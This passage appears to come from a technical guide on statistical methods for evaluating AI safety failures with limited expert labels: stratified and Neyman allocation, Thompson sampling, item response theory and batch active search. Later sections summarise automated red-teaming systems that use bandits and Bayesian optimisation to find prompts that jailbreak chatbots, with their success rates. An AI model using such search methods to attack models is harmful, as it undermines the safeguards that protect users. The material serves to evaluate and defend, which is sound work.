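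Suppose the pilot has ten labels from each stratum. The probability that all ten labels from A are passes is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If they are, the estimated standard deviation for A is zero, so the plug-in rule assigns no labels to A in the next batch. Without new labels, the estimate stays at zero for the batch after that. A tester who notices the mistake has to wait until the next round to correct it.

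If A's failure rate is 1%, treating it as zero lowers the estimate for the pool by only 0.6 points. But a stratum with a 5% failure rate would also produce ten passes in a row about 60% of the time. The tester would then underestimate the pool's failure rate by 3 points and have no sign of the error.

Stratum B has a true failure rate of 10%, but ten labels from it are all passes 35% of the time. In about 31% of pilots, the labels from A and B include no failures, so the plug-in rule puts all 270 remaining labels in C. The tester would then report a failure rate of about 4.0% with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, when the true rate is 7.6%. Over all possible pilots, the typical error is more than 2 points, which is larger than for a simple random sample.

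Economists have studied the same problem in experiments that divide people between a treatment and a control group. Cai and Rafi (2022) proved in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* that with a small pilot, the plug-in rule can give a less precise estimate than an even split, however large the rest of the experiment is. This happens when the groups are about equally variable, so there is little to gain from an uneven split, or when the outcomes have high kurtosis, meaning that much of the variance comes from rare extreme values. Rare failures produce high kurtosis. Outcomes with a 1% failure rate have a kurtosis of 98, compared with 3 for a bell curve.

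Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, tested the plug-in rule in simulations based on four field experiments. With a pilot of 30, the rule's average loss was infinite in six of nine cases, because some pilots led it to give a group no observations. In a design with strata, the average loss was finite, but the variance was 72% above the ideal, compared with at most 5.6% when the pilot was ignored.

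### How large should the pilot be?

Yamin recommends a pilot of roughly n^(2/3) labels from a total budget of n, or about 45 out of 300. *Adaptive Neyman Allocation* (2023) recommends assigning about T^(m/M) of the T subjects to stage m of an M-stage experiment. With 300 labels and three rounds, that means about 7 labels, then 45, then the rest, which is almost the same as the gap-dependent bandit schedule in the previous section.

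Both rules come from theory about two groups and leave out constants. Seven labels over three strata would reveal almost nothing about rare failures. With 45 labels, or 15 per stratum, a pilot would still find no failures in B about 21% of the time. With 100, that falls to 3%, but the pilot would find none in A 72% of the time. A tester who wants to estimate a low failure rate therefore has reason to use a larger first batch than they would for discovery. Those labels also count towards the final estimate. A first batch of 100, divided evenly, leaves 200 labels, which is enough to reach the Neyman division of 90, 136 and 74.

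### Quotas and smoothing

The simplest protection against a misleading pilot is a minimum quota for each stratum. If the tester reserves 50 of the 300 labels for each stratum, the standard error in the running example can't exceed about 1.57 points, however the other 150 are divided. That is close to the standard error of a simple random sample, so a misleading pilot can do little harm.

Yamin objects that the tester has to set a quota before seeing any evidence. A high quota prevents the ideal division even after a large pilot has identified it, while a low one gives little protection. Morikawa and colleagues still recommend minimum quotas for evaluations that inform deployment, because a rule that minimizes the error of one overall average may assign very few labels to a small group that matters for safety.

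Smoothing adds a few imaginary observations to the real ones. If the tester adds one failure and one pass to each stratum, ten passes in A give an estimated failure rate of 1 in 12, or 8%, instead of zero. Suppose the pilot finds no failures in A, one in B and four in C. With smoothing, the final division is 152 labels for A, 103 for B and 45 for C, and the standard error is 1.25 points. If B shows no failures either, the standard error is 1.29 points. Smoothing sends too many labels to A in both cases, but this harms the estimate far less than sending none.

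Yamin's proposal, the *Conditional Minimax Regret* rule, divides labels more cautiously when the pilot is smaller. It computes a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation, then picks the division with the smallest worst-case loss over all the values in those intervals. With two groups, this amounts to using the midpoint of each interval in Neyman's formula. Ten passes in A are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate up to 31%, and so with any standard deviation from 0 to 0.46. The midpoint is 0.23, more than twice the true value, so A still gets plenty of labels. As the pilot grows, the intervals shrink and the division approaches Neyman's.

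In Yamin's simulations, the average loss from this rule was never more than 0.09 percentage points above the loss from ignoring the pilot. With a pilot of 500, the rule achieved 47% of the possible gain in the design with strata, compared with 31% for the plug-in rule. However, a pilot of 500 is larger than the whole budget in the running example, and with small pilots the rule mostly keeps the default division.

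### TS-Neyman

Morikawa and colleagues developed a method for evaluating models on a pool divided into strata. It handles uncertainty about each stratum's σ by Thompson sampling, which here means drawing plausible values of σ at random.

The method starts from the exact gain from one more label. A stratum with N prompts and n labels contributes N²σ²/n to the variance, apart from a constant factor. One more label lowers that to N²σ²/(n + 1), so the gain is

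N²σ² / (n(n + 1)).

If the tester knew every σ, sending each next label to the stratum with the largest gain would give the best division at every budget, because each additional label in a stratum brings a smaller gain than the one before. The Huntington–Hill method, which divides US House seats among the states, uses the same calculation.

TS-Neyman replaces the unknown σ² with random draws:

1. Label at least two prompts from each stratum.
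2. For each stratum, draw a plausible variance from its posterior.
3. Use the draws to compute the gain from one more label in each stratum.
4. Label a prompt from the stratum with the largest gain.
5. Update that stratum's posterior and return to step 2.

When a stratum has few labels, its posterior is wide, so some of the drawn variances are high and the stratum keeps getting labels. If the prior counts as two observations and has a scale of 0.25, the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have, the variances drawn for A after ten passes average about 0.056. That is more than five times the true value of 0.0099, so A gets extra labels at first. The excess fades as more passes come in. Morikawa and colleagues proved that as the number of labels grows, the division approaches Neyman's and the estimate becomes as precise as if the tester had known the variances from the start.

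They tested the method on two simulated populations with five strata, the largest 50 times the size of the smallest. One had continuous losses between 0 and 1, and the other had yes-or-no errors with rates between 2% and 35%. For a third test, they used CivilComments, a public set of labeled online comments. They trained a text classifier, divided the comments into five strata by its confidence, and estimated its error rate. The table shows the squared error of each rule divided by that of Neyman allocation with known variances, for budgets between 100 and 2,000 labels.

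| Rule | Continuous losses | Yes-or-no errors | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 1.01–1.03 | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |
| Clipped gradient | 1.12–1.45 | 1.17–1.32 | 0.97–1.11 |
| Equal division | 1.36–1.42 | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Plug-in, two stages | 2.23–3.90 | 3.79–37.9 | 1.32–15.7 |
| Plug-in, one label at a time | 1.69–2.37 | 4.66–78.8 | 1.79–33.6 |

TS-Neyman's squared error was within 5% of the ideal on continuous losses, about 15% on yes-or-no errors and about 8% on CivilComments. A squared error 15% larger means a standard error only about 7% larger. Values below 1 are presumably simulation noise. The clipped gradient rule, which Morikawa and colleagues adapted from *Clip-OGD* (2023), adjusts the division in small steps and never lets a stratum's share fall below a slowly shrinking minimum. It did about as well as TS-Neyman on CivilComments, so random draws aren't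 the only way to avoid the trap.

The plug-in rules did worse relative to the ideal as the budget grew. On CivilComments, the one-at-a-time version had 1.8 times the ideal squared error with 100 labels and 34 times with 2,000. Extra labels don't help a stratum that the rule has stopped sampling. In a separate simulation with continuous outcomes, a slightly larger pilot fixed this. The plug-in rule had up to three times the ideal squared error with two starting labels per stratum, but was within 2% of the ideal with five. Rare failures need many more starting labels, since even ten labels from A are usually identical.

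### Planning a whole batch

Every result for TS-Neyman assumes that each label comes back before the tester chooses the next prompt. Morikawa and colleagues say that delayed feedback and batched sampling could distort early allocations, and they didn't test a batched version. Their formula is easy to adapt, though, because the gain depends on each stratum's variance and the number of labels requested from it. The tester has to wait for the experts' labels to update the variance estimate, but knows the number requested as soon as the request goes out.

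A batched version could work like this:

1. Compute each stratum's posterior from the labels that have come back.
2. Draw a plausible failure rate p for each stratum and convert it into a variance, p(1 − p).
3. Compute the gains, counting pending labels and prompts already in the new batch as if their labels had arrived.
4. Add a prompt from the stratum with the largest gain, then repeat from step 2 with fresh draws until the batch is full.

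Because of the counting in step 3, each prompt added to a stratum lowers the gain from the next one there, so the batch spreads across strata. Otherwise, the stratum that looked most valuable at the start could fill most of the batch.

Suppose the first batch in the running example is split evenly, and the experts find no failures among 33 prompts from A, 3 among 33 from B and 14 among 34 from C. With a uniform prior, and averages in place of random draws, the second batch has 49 prompts from A, 45 from B and 6 from C. Suppose the experts find no failures in A, 5 in B and 2 in C in that batch, which is close to what the true rates imply. The third batch then has 12, 58 and 30 prompts, which brings the totals to 94, 136 and 70. The standard error is 1.15 points, the same as for the ideal division. With one failure in A instead of none, the totals would be 117, 121 and 62, and the standard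 error would be 1.17 points.

An equal split of all 300 labels would have given 1.19, so adapting gains almost nothing here. The gain would be larger in a pool like the ones Morikawa and colleagues simulated, where equal division had a squared error 36% to 49% above the ideal. The tester can estimate the gain before the first batch by calculating the standard errors for a few plausible sets of failure rates. If equal or proportional division comes close to the ideal in all of them, there is little reason to adapt.

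### Allocations that need no feedback

If the tester can estimate the standard deviations without expert labels, delay does no harm, and the tester can send out all the cases for labeling in one batch. Rough estimates are good enough. A tester who guessed failure rates of 3%, 10% and 30% for the three strata would be wrong about stratum A's rate by a factor of three, but would still get a standard error of 1.19 points. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the tester samples at random within every stratum.

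A judge's verdicts can replace the guesses. Before any human labelling, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) groups the pool by the judge's confidence and uses the uncertainty in the judge's labels to set how many human labels each group gets.

A biased judge has little effect on the allocation when failures are common. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that on R-Judge, a benchmark of 568 conversations labelled by experts for safety risks, the experts found a risk in about 52.5% of conversations and the judge in 65.5%. Those rates imply standard deviations of 0.50 and 0.48, so an allocation based on the judge would hardly change. The same 13-point error matters much more at low failure rates. A stratum with a true rate of 1% and a judged rate of 14% would get about three and a half times its proper weight. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted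 Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) shows that if the judge's verdicts also go into the estimate, the allocation should depend on how much the judge's errors vary. The section on judges covers that case.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step method that uses a surrogate, a cheaper model that answers the same questions as the model under test.

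1. The surrogate answers every question ten times. A program groups answers with the same meaning and computes the *semantic entropy*, which is zero if all ten agree and rises as they spread over more meanings.
2. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum. The rest go into four strata of equal size, from low to high entropy.
3. For each stratum, the tester computes the average share of answers that fall in the largest group. Call this share q. The allocation is proportional to N × (√(q(1 − q)) + 0.75), where N is the number of questions in the stratum.
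4. The tester draws questions at random within each stratum and gets them labelled.

The method assumes that the main model's results vary most on questions where the surrogate gives inconsistent answers. The 0.75 is a form of smoothing that keeps the zero-entropy stratum from losing nearly all its labels.

On four question-answering benchmarks, the method needed between 15% and 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same precision, with an average saving of 22.9%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 under uniform sampling. In a more detailed test on one benchmark, the method's squared error averaged 83.7% of that for uniform sampling. Neyman allocation with known variances achieved 82.8% with the same strata, so the surrogate was almost as useful as the known variances for dividing the labels.

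Liu and colleagues chose only benchmarks with answer keys, because noise in the grading would obscure the sampling method's errors, and they describe open-ended answers as a remaining challenge. The labels therefore came from answer keys rather than experts, and none of the benchmarks measures safety.

Semantic entropy could also mislead in a safety test. A surrogate that gives the same dangerous answer ten times has zero entropy, and so does one that refuses ten times. If the main model behaves the same way, the zero-entropy stratum mixes sure failures with sure passes, which makes it highly variable, yet the formula treats it as the least variable. Forming the strata by how often the surrogate complies, instead of by how much its answers vary, would probably help, but this is untested.

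The offset of 0.75 may also be too large for rare failures. Since √(q(1 − q)) is at most 0.5, adding 0.75 means that, apart from rounding, no prompt can be more than 1.67 times as likely as another to go to an expert. In the running example, Neyman allocation samples prompts in C at nearly five times the rate of those in A. Even with the true standard deviations, adding 0.75 to each would give a standard error of 1.28 points, about halfway between proportional division and the ideal. Liu and colleagues tried offsets from 0.5 to 5 and found little difference between 0.5 and 1, but they tried nothing smaller.

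### Running the same prompt many times

So far each prompt has had one stored response. Most language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran the same prompts repeatedly on a small Gemma model and found a failure rate of about 5.5% even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove most of the randomness.

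To estimate the average failure rate, it is better to spend each expert label on a new prompt than on repeated runs of the same one. With 300 labels, for example, a tester should label 300 prompts once rather than 30 prompts ten times. A second response to the same prompt adds less information about the pool because it doesn't show how prompts differ. But with single runs, the tester can't distinguish a pool in which 5% of prompts always fail from one in which every prompt fails 5% of the time. In the second pool, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed with any prompt.

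In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate how many prompts are reliable. A prompt is reliable if the model behaves as it should on more than a chosen share of runs, such as 80% or 95%. The prior for each prompt's rate of good runs is Beta(a, b), a standard distribution for unknown rates. After r good runs out of n, the posterior is Beta(a + r, b + n − r). The tester can use it to compute g, the probability that the prompt falls short of the threshold. Each prompt adds g(1 − g) to the variance of the count of reliable prompts, and this contribution is largest when g is 0.5.

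The next run goes to the prompt where it should reduce that variance most. The tester computes what the variance would be after a good run and after a bad one, then averages the two, weighted by the current probability of each result. Suppose the threshold is 80%, the prior is uniform and two prompts have had four runs each. The first prompt had four good runs, so there is a 33% chance that it falls short, and one more run should lower its variance of 0.220 by about 0.021. The second had two good runs and two bad ones, so it already has a 94% chance of falling short, and one more run should lower its variance by only 0.0017. The method therefore reruns the first prompt, even though the second prompt's results were more mixed.

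On two benchmarks for AI agents, Kher and colleagues found that this rule needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than running every prompt equally often. It needed over 50% fewer on MT-Bench, which compares the answers of two chatbots. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, it saved no runs at the 95% threshold used in their main results, but it saved 54% to 84% at thresholds of 80% or lower.

The threshold makes such a difference because the model refused nearly all of the requests almost every time. With a uniform prior, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a prompt's refusal rate is above 95%, but only 13 to be that sure it is above 80%. At the 80% threshold, most prompts soon reach that certainty, and the rule can assign more runs to the few that haven't. At the 95% threshold, nearly every prompt stays uncertain for dozens of runs, so there is no reason to favour some over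 others. Testers of well-trained models are likely to have the same problem, since they usually want to confirm very high refusal rates.

The labels in these experiments came quickly. A language model judged the chatbot comparisons, and for JailbreakBench the researchers picked out responses containing stock refusal phrases and checked the rest by hand. The rule updates after every run, thousands of times, which is impossible when labels take two weeks. The rule is more useful where an automated judge is good enough to label the runs, so that experts can examine the prompts found to be unreliable.

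### What item response theory adds

Information from earlier models can also help the tester choose prompts. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed to analyse exams, estimates two properties of each question from the results of many test-takers. *Difficulty*, b, is the level of ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of passing. *Discrimination*, a, measures how sharply the chance of passing rises around that level. For a test-taker with ability θ,

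chance of passing = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

When an AI model is tested on safety prompts, it passes a prompt by responding safely. The information a prompt provides about the model's ability θ is a²P(1 − P), where a is the prompt's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. This is highest for prompts with high discrimination that the model has an even chance of passing. An adaptive test picks the most informative prompt, updates the estimate of θ and picks again.

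Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried adaptive testing on six safety benchmarks, aiming to rank models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with a rank correlation of at least 0.9. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 prompts were enough, a reduction of 99.9%. Reductions on three other benchmarks were between 80% and 95%. On HarmBench, the adaptive test was no better than a random selection of the same size. On SafetyBench, random selection reached the target with about 556 questions, while the adaptive test hadn't reached it with 3,000.

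*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimated scores as well as rankings, using responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen prompts gave an error 18% to 34% lower than ten random ones. With 25 prompts, the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. A tester with 300 labels for one system has far more than the small numbers at which these methods helped most on single benchmarks.

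They also found that the safety benchmarks measure more than one quality. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. These three were strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of requests whose harm depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Allocating labels to estimate one overall score may therefore produce a precise but unhelpful number, so it is safer to set a separate target for each kind of failure that matters.

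The adaptive tests need an immediate verdict after every prompt, but both papers also built fixed tests, which could go to experts in a single batch. For strictness in refusing, the 25-prompt fixed test by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.2 for 25 random prompts. For contextual harm, the errors were much closer, at 6.5 points for the fixed test and 6.7 for random prompts.

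With expert grading, the main obstacle is the number of labels needed to build such a test. Even HarmBench, one of the smaller benchmarks in the work of Spagliardi and colleagues, required 30,800 labels for 77 models on 400 prompts. Automatic judges and answer keys supplied most of the labels in both papers, and no panel of specialists could produce that many.

The selection also depends on how earlier models behaved. Both papers drop prompts on which the models hardly differ, since these can't help rank them. If every earlier model refused a certain request, that request won't be in the short test, and a new model that answers it will look as safe as the others. A random sample from the full pool would at least have a known chance of including the request.

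## How can a batch be filled to find as many failures as possible?

When the goal is to find failures, a label that shows a pass is wasted unless it helps the tester choose later prompts. The simplest rule is to rank the pool by each prompt's estimated chance of causing a failure and send the top prompts to the experts.

In the running example, ranking by the true failure rates puts all 300 labels in stratum C. This finds about 120 failures, compared with 44 for the Neyman division and 23 for a random draw. However, it misses all 360 failures in A and B and leaves the tester's beliefs about those strata untested.

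Ranking prompts by their estimated chance of exposing a failure also tends to fill a batch with near-duplicates. The estimates usually come from a surrogate, a statistical model that learns from earlier labels and gives similar prompts similar scores. If one wording of a request scores high, its paraphrases do too, and they take the next places in the batch. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (Hu and Mussmann, 2025) describes the same problem in choosing training examples for a classifier, where several examples can each look informative but together add little more than one of them would.

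### When near-duplicates do harm

Suppose the batch has room for two of three candidate prompts. Two are paraphrases of the same request, and the model either fails on both or passes on both, with a 50% chance of each. The third is about something else, and the model has a 40% chance of failing on it, regardless of how it does on the others.

| Prompts in the batch | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures after ten more labels |
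|---|---|---|---|
| Both paraphrases | 1.0 | 50% | 8.0 |
| One paraphrase and the third prompt | 0.9 | 70% | 8.8 |

The last column assumes a second round of ten labels. The pool has at least ten more paraphrases of each of the two requests, and all paraphrases of a request have the same outcome. The tester can also use unrelated prompts, which fail 30% of the time. Sending both paraphrases gives the tester a 50% chance of finding a request that always fails, which yields ten more failures in the second round. Otherwise the best option is the other request, with four expected failures. The expected total is 1.0 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 8.0. The mixed batch gives a 70% chance of finding a request that always fails. If it finds none, the tester uses the unrelated prompts and expects three failures, so the total is 0.9 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 8.8.

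If this were the last batch and every failure counted equally, the paraphrases would be the better choice, because the expected number of failures in a batch is the sum of the individual chances, even if the outcomes are linked. Jiang and colleagues note that simple ranking is therefore optimal for the last batch. In earlier batches, variety helps because the tester learns about more of the pool. In this example, the mixed batch is better as long as at least two labels remain. Variety also helps in any batch if a second failure of the same kind is worth less than the first.

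### Drawing each place at random

Thompson sampling, which TS-Neyman applies to variances, can also guide a search for failures. To choose one prompt, the tester draws a plausible failure rate for each stratum from its posterior, then picks a prompt from the stratum with the highest draw. To fill a batch, the tester repeats the draws independently for each place in it, using the same posteriors because no new labels have arrived. On average, this divides the batch in proportion to each stratum's current probability of having the highest failure rate, as Karpov and Zhang do.

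In the earlier growing schedule of 26, 107 and 167 prompts, suppose the first batch finds no failures among 9 prompts from A, one among 9 from B and three among 8 from C. With a uniform prior, C has an 86% probability of being the worst stratum, B 11% and A 2%. The second batch then has on average 92 prompts from C, 12 from B and 3 from A. It should find about 38 failures, compared with 43 if every prompt came from C, but including A and B protects against a misleading first batch.

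Rules without randomness don't spread a batch in this way. An *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule scores each stratum by its observed failure rate plus a bonus that shrinks as labels accumulate. If the tester updates the scores only when labels return, the same stratum keeps the highest score and gets all 107 places. Counting pending labels in the bonus reduces this problem.

Thompson sampling over strata doesn't distinguish between prompts in the same stratum. If C is full of paraphrases, the batch will be too.

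### Looking ahead to the remaining labels

The forward-looking rule that did well in the drug searches of Jiang and colleagues makes the same kind of calculation as the last column of the table above. To choose a single prompt, it adds two numbers:

1. the prompt's own chance of failing;
2. the number of failures the tester could expect from the rest of the budget, after seeing this prompt's label and then sending all the remaining labels at once to the prompts with the highest chances.

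The second number is high for prompts whose labels would change the tester's plans. It shrinks as the budget runs out, so the rule favors exploration at first and ends with simple ranking, without a setting to balance the two.

Because the rule explores early, the tester has to know the real budget. In a search for metal alloys that form glasses, the rule found an average of 94.5 such alloys in the first 100 labels when it was set for a budget of 100, but only 89.0 when it was set for 900. Simple ranking found 90.8. A tester who plans for three rounds and then loses the third may therefore find fewer failures than simple ranking would have found.

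The calculation is too large to do exactly for a batch. A batch of 100 prompts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, each of which could lead to a different plan, and there are too many possible batches to compare them all. Practical methods therefore add one prompt at a time and approximate the effect of the labels that haven't arrived.

### Guessing the pending labels

One approximation is to guess the label of each prompt as it joins the batch, then update the surrogate as if the guess were true. When the real labels arrive, they replace the guesses.

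In the three-prompt example, suppose one paraphrase is already in the batch. If the tester assumes it will pass, the other paraphrase's chance of failing drops from 50% to zero, so the third prompt goes in next. If the tester assumes it will fail, the other paraphrase's chance rises to 100%, so that paraphrase goes in instead. Assuming a pass therefore steers the tester away from prompts similar to those already in the batch. Jiang and colleagues showed that combining the assumption of a pass with simple ranking comes close to maximising the chance of at least one success in the batch, which here means a failing prompt.

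They also tested several kinds of guess with the forward-looking rule on the ten drug datasets, where an active compound is the equivalent of a failure.

| Assumption about each pending label | Found with batches of 5 | Batches of 25 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always inactive (a pass) | 293.6 | 280.7 | 241.0 |
| The more likely outcome | 293.8 | 274.4 | 203.1 |
| One random draw from the surrogate | 289.9 | 255.0 | 161.2 |
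| Always active (a failure) | 269.4 | 210.3 | 148.7 |
| Average over 32 random sets of labels | 300.8 | 288.8 | 263.5 |

In small batches, all the ways of guessing the missing labels except the optimistic assumption perform about equally well, but in batches of 100 the choice matters a great deal. Averaging over many random sets of labels worked best. If the tester can make only one guess, assuming a pass is safest.

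Guessing results isn't enough without looking ahead. Adding the assumption of a pass to simple ranking left the totals unchanged at every batch size, including 208.2 with batches of 100. A cruder attempt at exploration filled part of each batch with the compounds whose surrogate predictions were least certain and the rest with the most promising ones. It did worse, and with batches of 100 the best of nine mixtures found only 172.1.

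Hu and Mussmann also recommend averaging over random sets of labels, although their goal was an accurate classifier. Two older methods from engineering design, Constant Liar and Kriging Believer, fill in one fixed outcome for each pending result. Hu and Mussmann instead drew ten sets of labels from the surrogate and chose the next item by its average benefit across all ten. They compared this with other methods based on the same kind of probability model, on 11 datasets and with three labelling budgets. Averaging was best or statistically tied for best 99.7% of the time, compared with 93.4% for a single most-likely guess and 68.3% for taking the top-scoring items. On the datasets where they tried both, batches of 20 did about as well as choosing one item at a time. Both papers took all their labels from existing datasets, so no expert had to supply them during the experiments.

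### Adding variety directly

A tester can also reward variety without guessing any labels. A *determinantal point process* is a random way of choosing a set that favours items unlike one another. In a common version, the probability of choosing a pair of prompts is proportional to

p₁ × p₂ × (1 − s²),

where p₁ and p₂ are their chances of failing and s is the similarity of their texts, from 0 to 1. If the two paraphrases above have a similarity of 0.9, their weight is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.19, or about 0.05. If each has a similarity of 0.1 to the third prompt, the weight of a mixed pair is about 0.20. There are two mixed pairs, so the process picks both paraphrases only about 11% of the time. For larger sets, a determinant, calculated from the whole table of similarities, replaces the last factor.

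The simplest alternative is a penalty that lowers a prompt's score when it resembles prompts already chosen. Both methods need a measure of similarity, and similar wording is only a rough sign that two prompts fail for the same reason, since two requests may share almost no words and still exploit the same weakness. The surrogate's predictions have the same problem at first, but they can improve as labels come in.

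### How red-teaming systems choose their tests

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced Bayesian Red Teaming, an early system that combined a surrogate with both kinds of variety. The surrogate was a Gaussian process, which predicts a prompt's result from those of similar prompts and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The system scored each prompt by how far its result might exceed the best so far, minus a penalty for sharing word sequences with failures already found. It adjusted the penalty according to how varied those failures were. It then chose a batch using a determinantal point process, which favors sets of prompts that differ from one another.

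In an experiment on BlenderBot, an early chatbot, the method had a budget of 20,000 tests and a pool of a million machine-written messages. Of the messages it chose, 10.3% led to offensive replies, compared with 0.8% of randomly chosen ones. The failures were also slightly more varied. A version that could edit the messages reached 39.1%, but the edited messages no longer belonged to the fixed pool.

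A classifier supplied all the verdicts. Lee and colleagues suggest human annotators as future work.

One of their comparisons, on another pool, is especially relevant when labels are slow. The learned rule had a success rate of 11.4%, while sending the messages that the classifier rated most offensive, with no feedback from the chatbot, had a success rate of 41.5%. Combining the two reached 52.5%. A score available from the start can therefore help find more failures than thousands of verdicts. The comparison probably overstates how well the classifier's ratings work, because the same classifier judged the results and read each message together with the reply, so an offensive message could have made a harmless reply look worse.

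Red-Bandit, by Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), uses a bandit algorithm to choose which of ten attack styles to try next. A separately trained version of a small language model writes the prompts for each style. The paper tests an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule and a simpler rule that uses the best style so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The feedback comes from running Llama Guard, a safety classifier, on each response.

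The system was tested on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and an attack counted as successful if the response contained none of a list of refusal phrases. With one attempt per instruction, the UCB version succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o 29.8% of the time, well below the 48.2% of an earlier method that doesn't adapt to the target. With ten attempts, it succeeded at least once for 93.3% of instructions, compared with 82.4% for the earlier method. Some of that improvement may come from trying several styles, which a tester could do in a single batch, though learning which style works requires feedback between attempts.

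*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a much larger set of options, which combines about 50,000 harmful requests with about 13,000 tactics. For each test, the system picks 500 combinations at random, and a small neural network predicts how well each will work and how uncertain that prediction is. The system then draws a plausible score for each combination and tests the one with the highest score. This is Thompson sampling again, but the network can apply what it learns from one combination to others with similar meanings.

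Across 10,000 tests of Meta's Llama 3 70B, random combinations succeeded 8.8% of the time. A cautious version of the system, which explored more, succeeded 15.5% of the time, and an aggressive version 45.0%. These rates cover only the tests each method chose, so they don't measure how often the model fails across a pool of tests. The success labels came from another safety classifier, Llama Guard 2.

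The most useful result for a tester with slow labels is that training the system on one model helped it find failures in another without further learning. After training on the smaller Mistral 7B, the aggressive version succeeded 25.4% of the time against Llama 3 70B, nearly three times the rate for random combinations. A tester could learn which prompts tend to work from an earlier model with fast verdicts, and use that to fill the first batch for a new one. Nobody has tested this with expert labels, and the new model may fail in ways the earlier one didn't.

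CART, which Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) developed at Microsoft Research, uses Thompson sampling to choose among 12 categories of risk. It starts with the same uniform prior as the example above and tests each category once. After that, it mostly chooses categories by random draws from the posteriors. To keep the tests varied, the language model that writes them receives short descriptions of the 12 most recent tests and the five with the highest risk scores, and has to change something, such as the subject, language or format.

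In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 found no failures and the 13th found one. CART used 58 of the last 87 tests on the two weakest categories. If the tester had sent a similar number of tests in one batch, CART could not have reacted to the first failure before the run ended.

Zhang and colleagues also varied which models wrote and judged the tests, with Kimi K2.6 as the target. Replaying fixed prompts produced failures in at most 5.5% of tests, while CART's rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%. The choice of test writer accounted for 74% of the variation and the choice of judge for about 6%. The experiments don't separate the effect of Thompson sampling from the effect of rewriting the prompts, but a tester may gain more from better candidate prompts than from a better rule for choosing among them. Language models gave every verdict, including those in a later check of the judge.

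In all four systems, an automatic verdict came back quickly and shaped the next choice, so none of them ran with delayed expert labels. The experiments by Zymet and colleagues took 10 to 12 hours for 10,000 tests, or about four seconds per test. The tester in the running example gets 300 verdicts and can use them to change the plan twice. The selection rules still work in principle, but the published success rates are weak evidence of how much the rules would help with so few labels and updates.

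### Batches for human evaluators

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, October 2026) comes closer to the expert's situation, though it uses simulated people. It studies how to pick the best few items from a pool when evaluators can either rate one item thumbs-up or thumbs-down or say which of two items is better. A tester could use the same approach to find the most serious failures by asking experts which of two responses is more dangerous.

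Their method starts with an estimate of each item's quality and a measure of how uncertain it is. Mistakes are most likely for items near the cut-off between selected and rejected, so the method looks for evaluations that reduce uncertainty there. It builds a batch in a loop:

1. For each possible evaluation, compute how much it should reduce the expected error in the selection, relative to its cost.
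2. Add the evaluation with the largest reduction.
3. Lower the uncertainty as if the result had arrived, but leave the quality estimates unchanged.
4. Repeat until the batch is full.

Step 3 doesn't require guessing an evaluation's result, because the method can calculate how much uncertainty the evaluation should remove on average, whichever way it turns out. Counting pending results stops the same few items from filling the batch, as in the batched version of TS-Neyman.

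In the simulations, ratings were correct 75% of the time and comparisons 85%, but each comparison used two or three times as much of the budget as a rating. The method used most of its early budget on ratings, to separate good items from bad ones, and later moved to comparisons between items near the cut-off. At the end of the budget, Goldberger and Rudi switch to a rule based only on the immediate effect on the selection. The same reasoning favours simple ranking in the last batch of a search for failures.

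Batching lowered the quality of the selected items. With 32 rounds, their shortfall from the true best was 5% to 8% larger than when the method received every result before choosing the next evaluation. With four rounds, it was 31% to 145% larger. But with pools of 80 and 160 items, four rounds of this method still beat a strong short-sighted method that received each result immediately. The simulated evaluators were independent, and the method was given their average accuracy. When they were much more accurate than it assumed, the shortfall was as much as 74% larger than with the correct assumption.

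### Is the hundredth failure worth a label?

So far every failure has counted equally, which can hide how many different requests the failures came from. In Zymet and colleagues' tests against Llama 3 70B, the aggressive version had 4,500 successes from 1,052 different harmful requests, while random combination had 876 successes from 864 requests. The cautious version had far fewer successes than the aggressive one, at 1,552, but they came from more requests, at 1,321.

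Nguyen and Garnett (2023), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, choose between these outcomes by dividing the targets into classes and making each new discovery in a class worth less than the one before. In their main example, m discoveries in a class are worth log(1 + m), so the first is worth 0.69 and the hundredth about 0.01, or 70 times less. If m discoveries are worth √m instead, the hundredth is worth 20 times less than the first.

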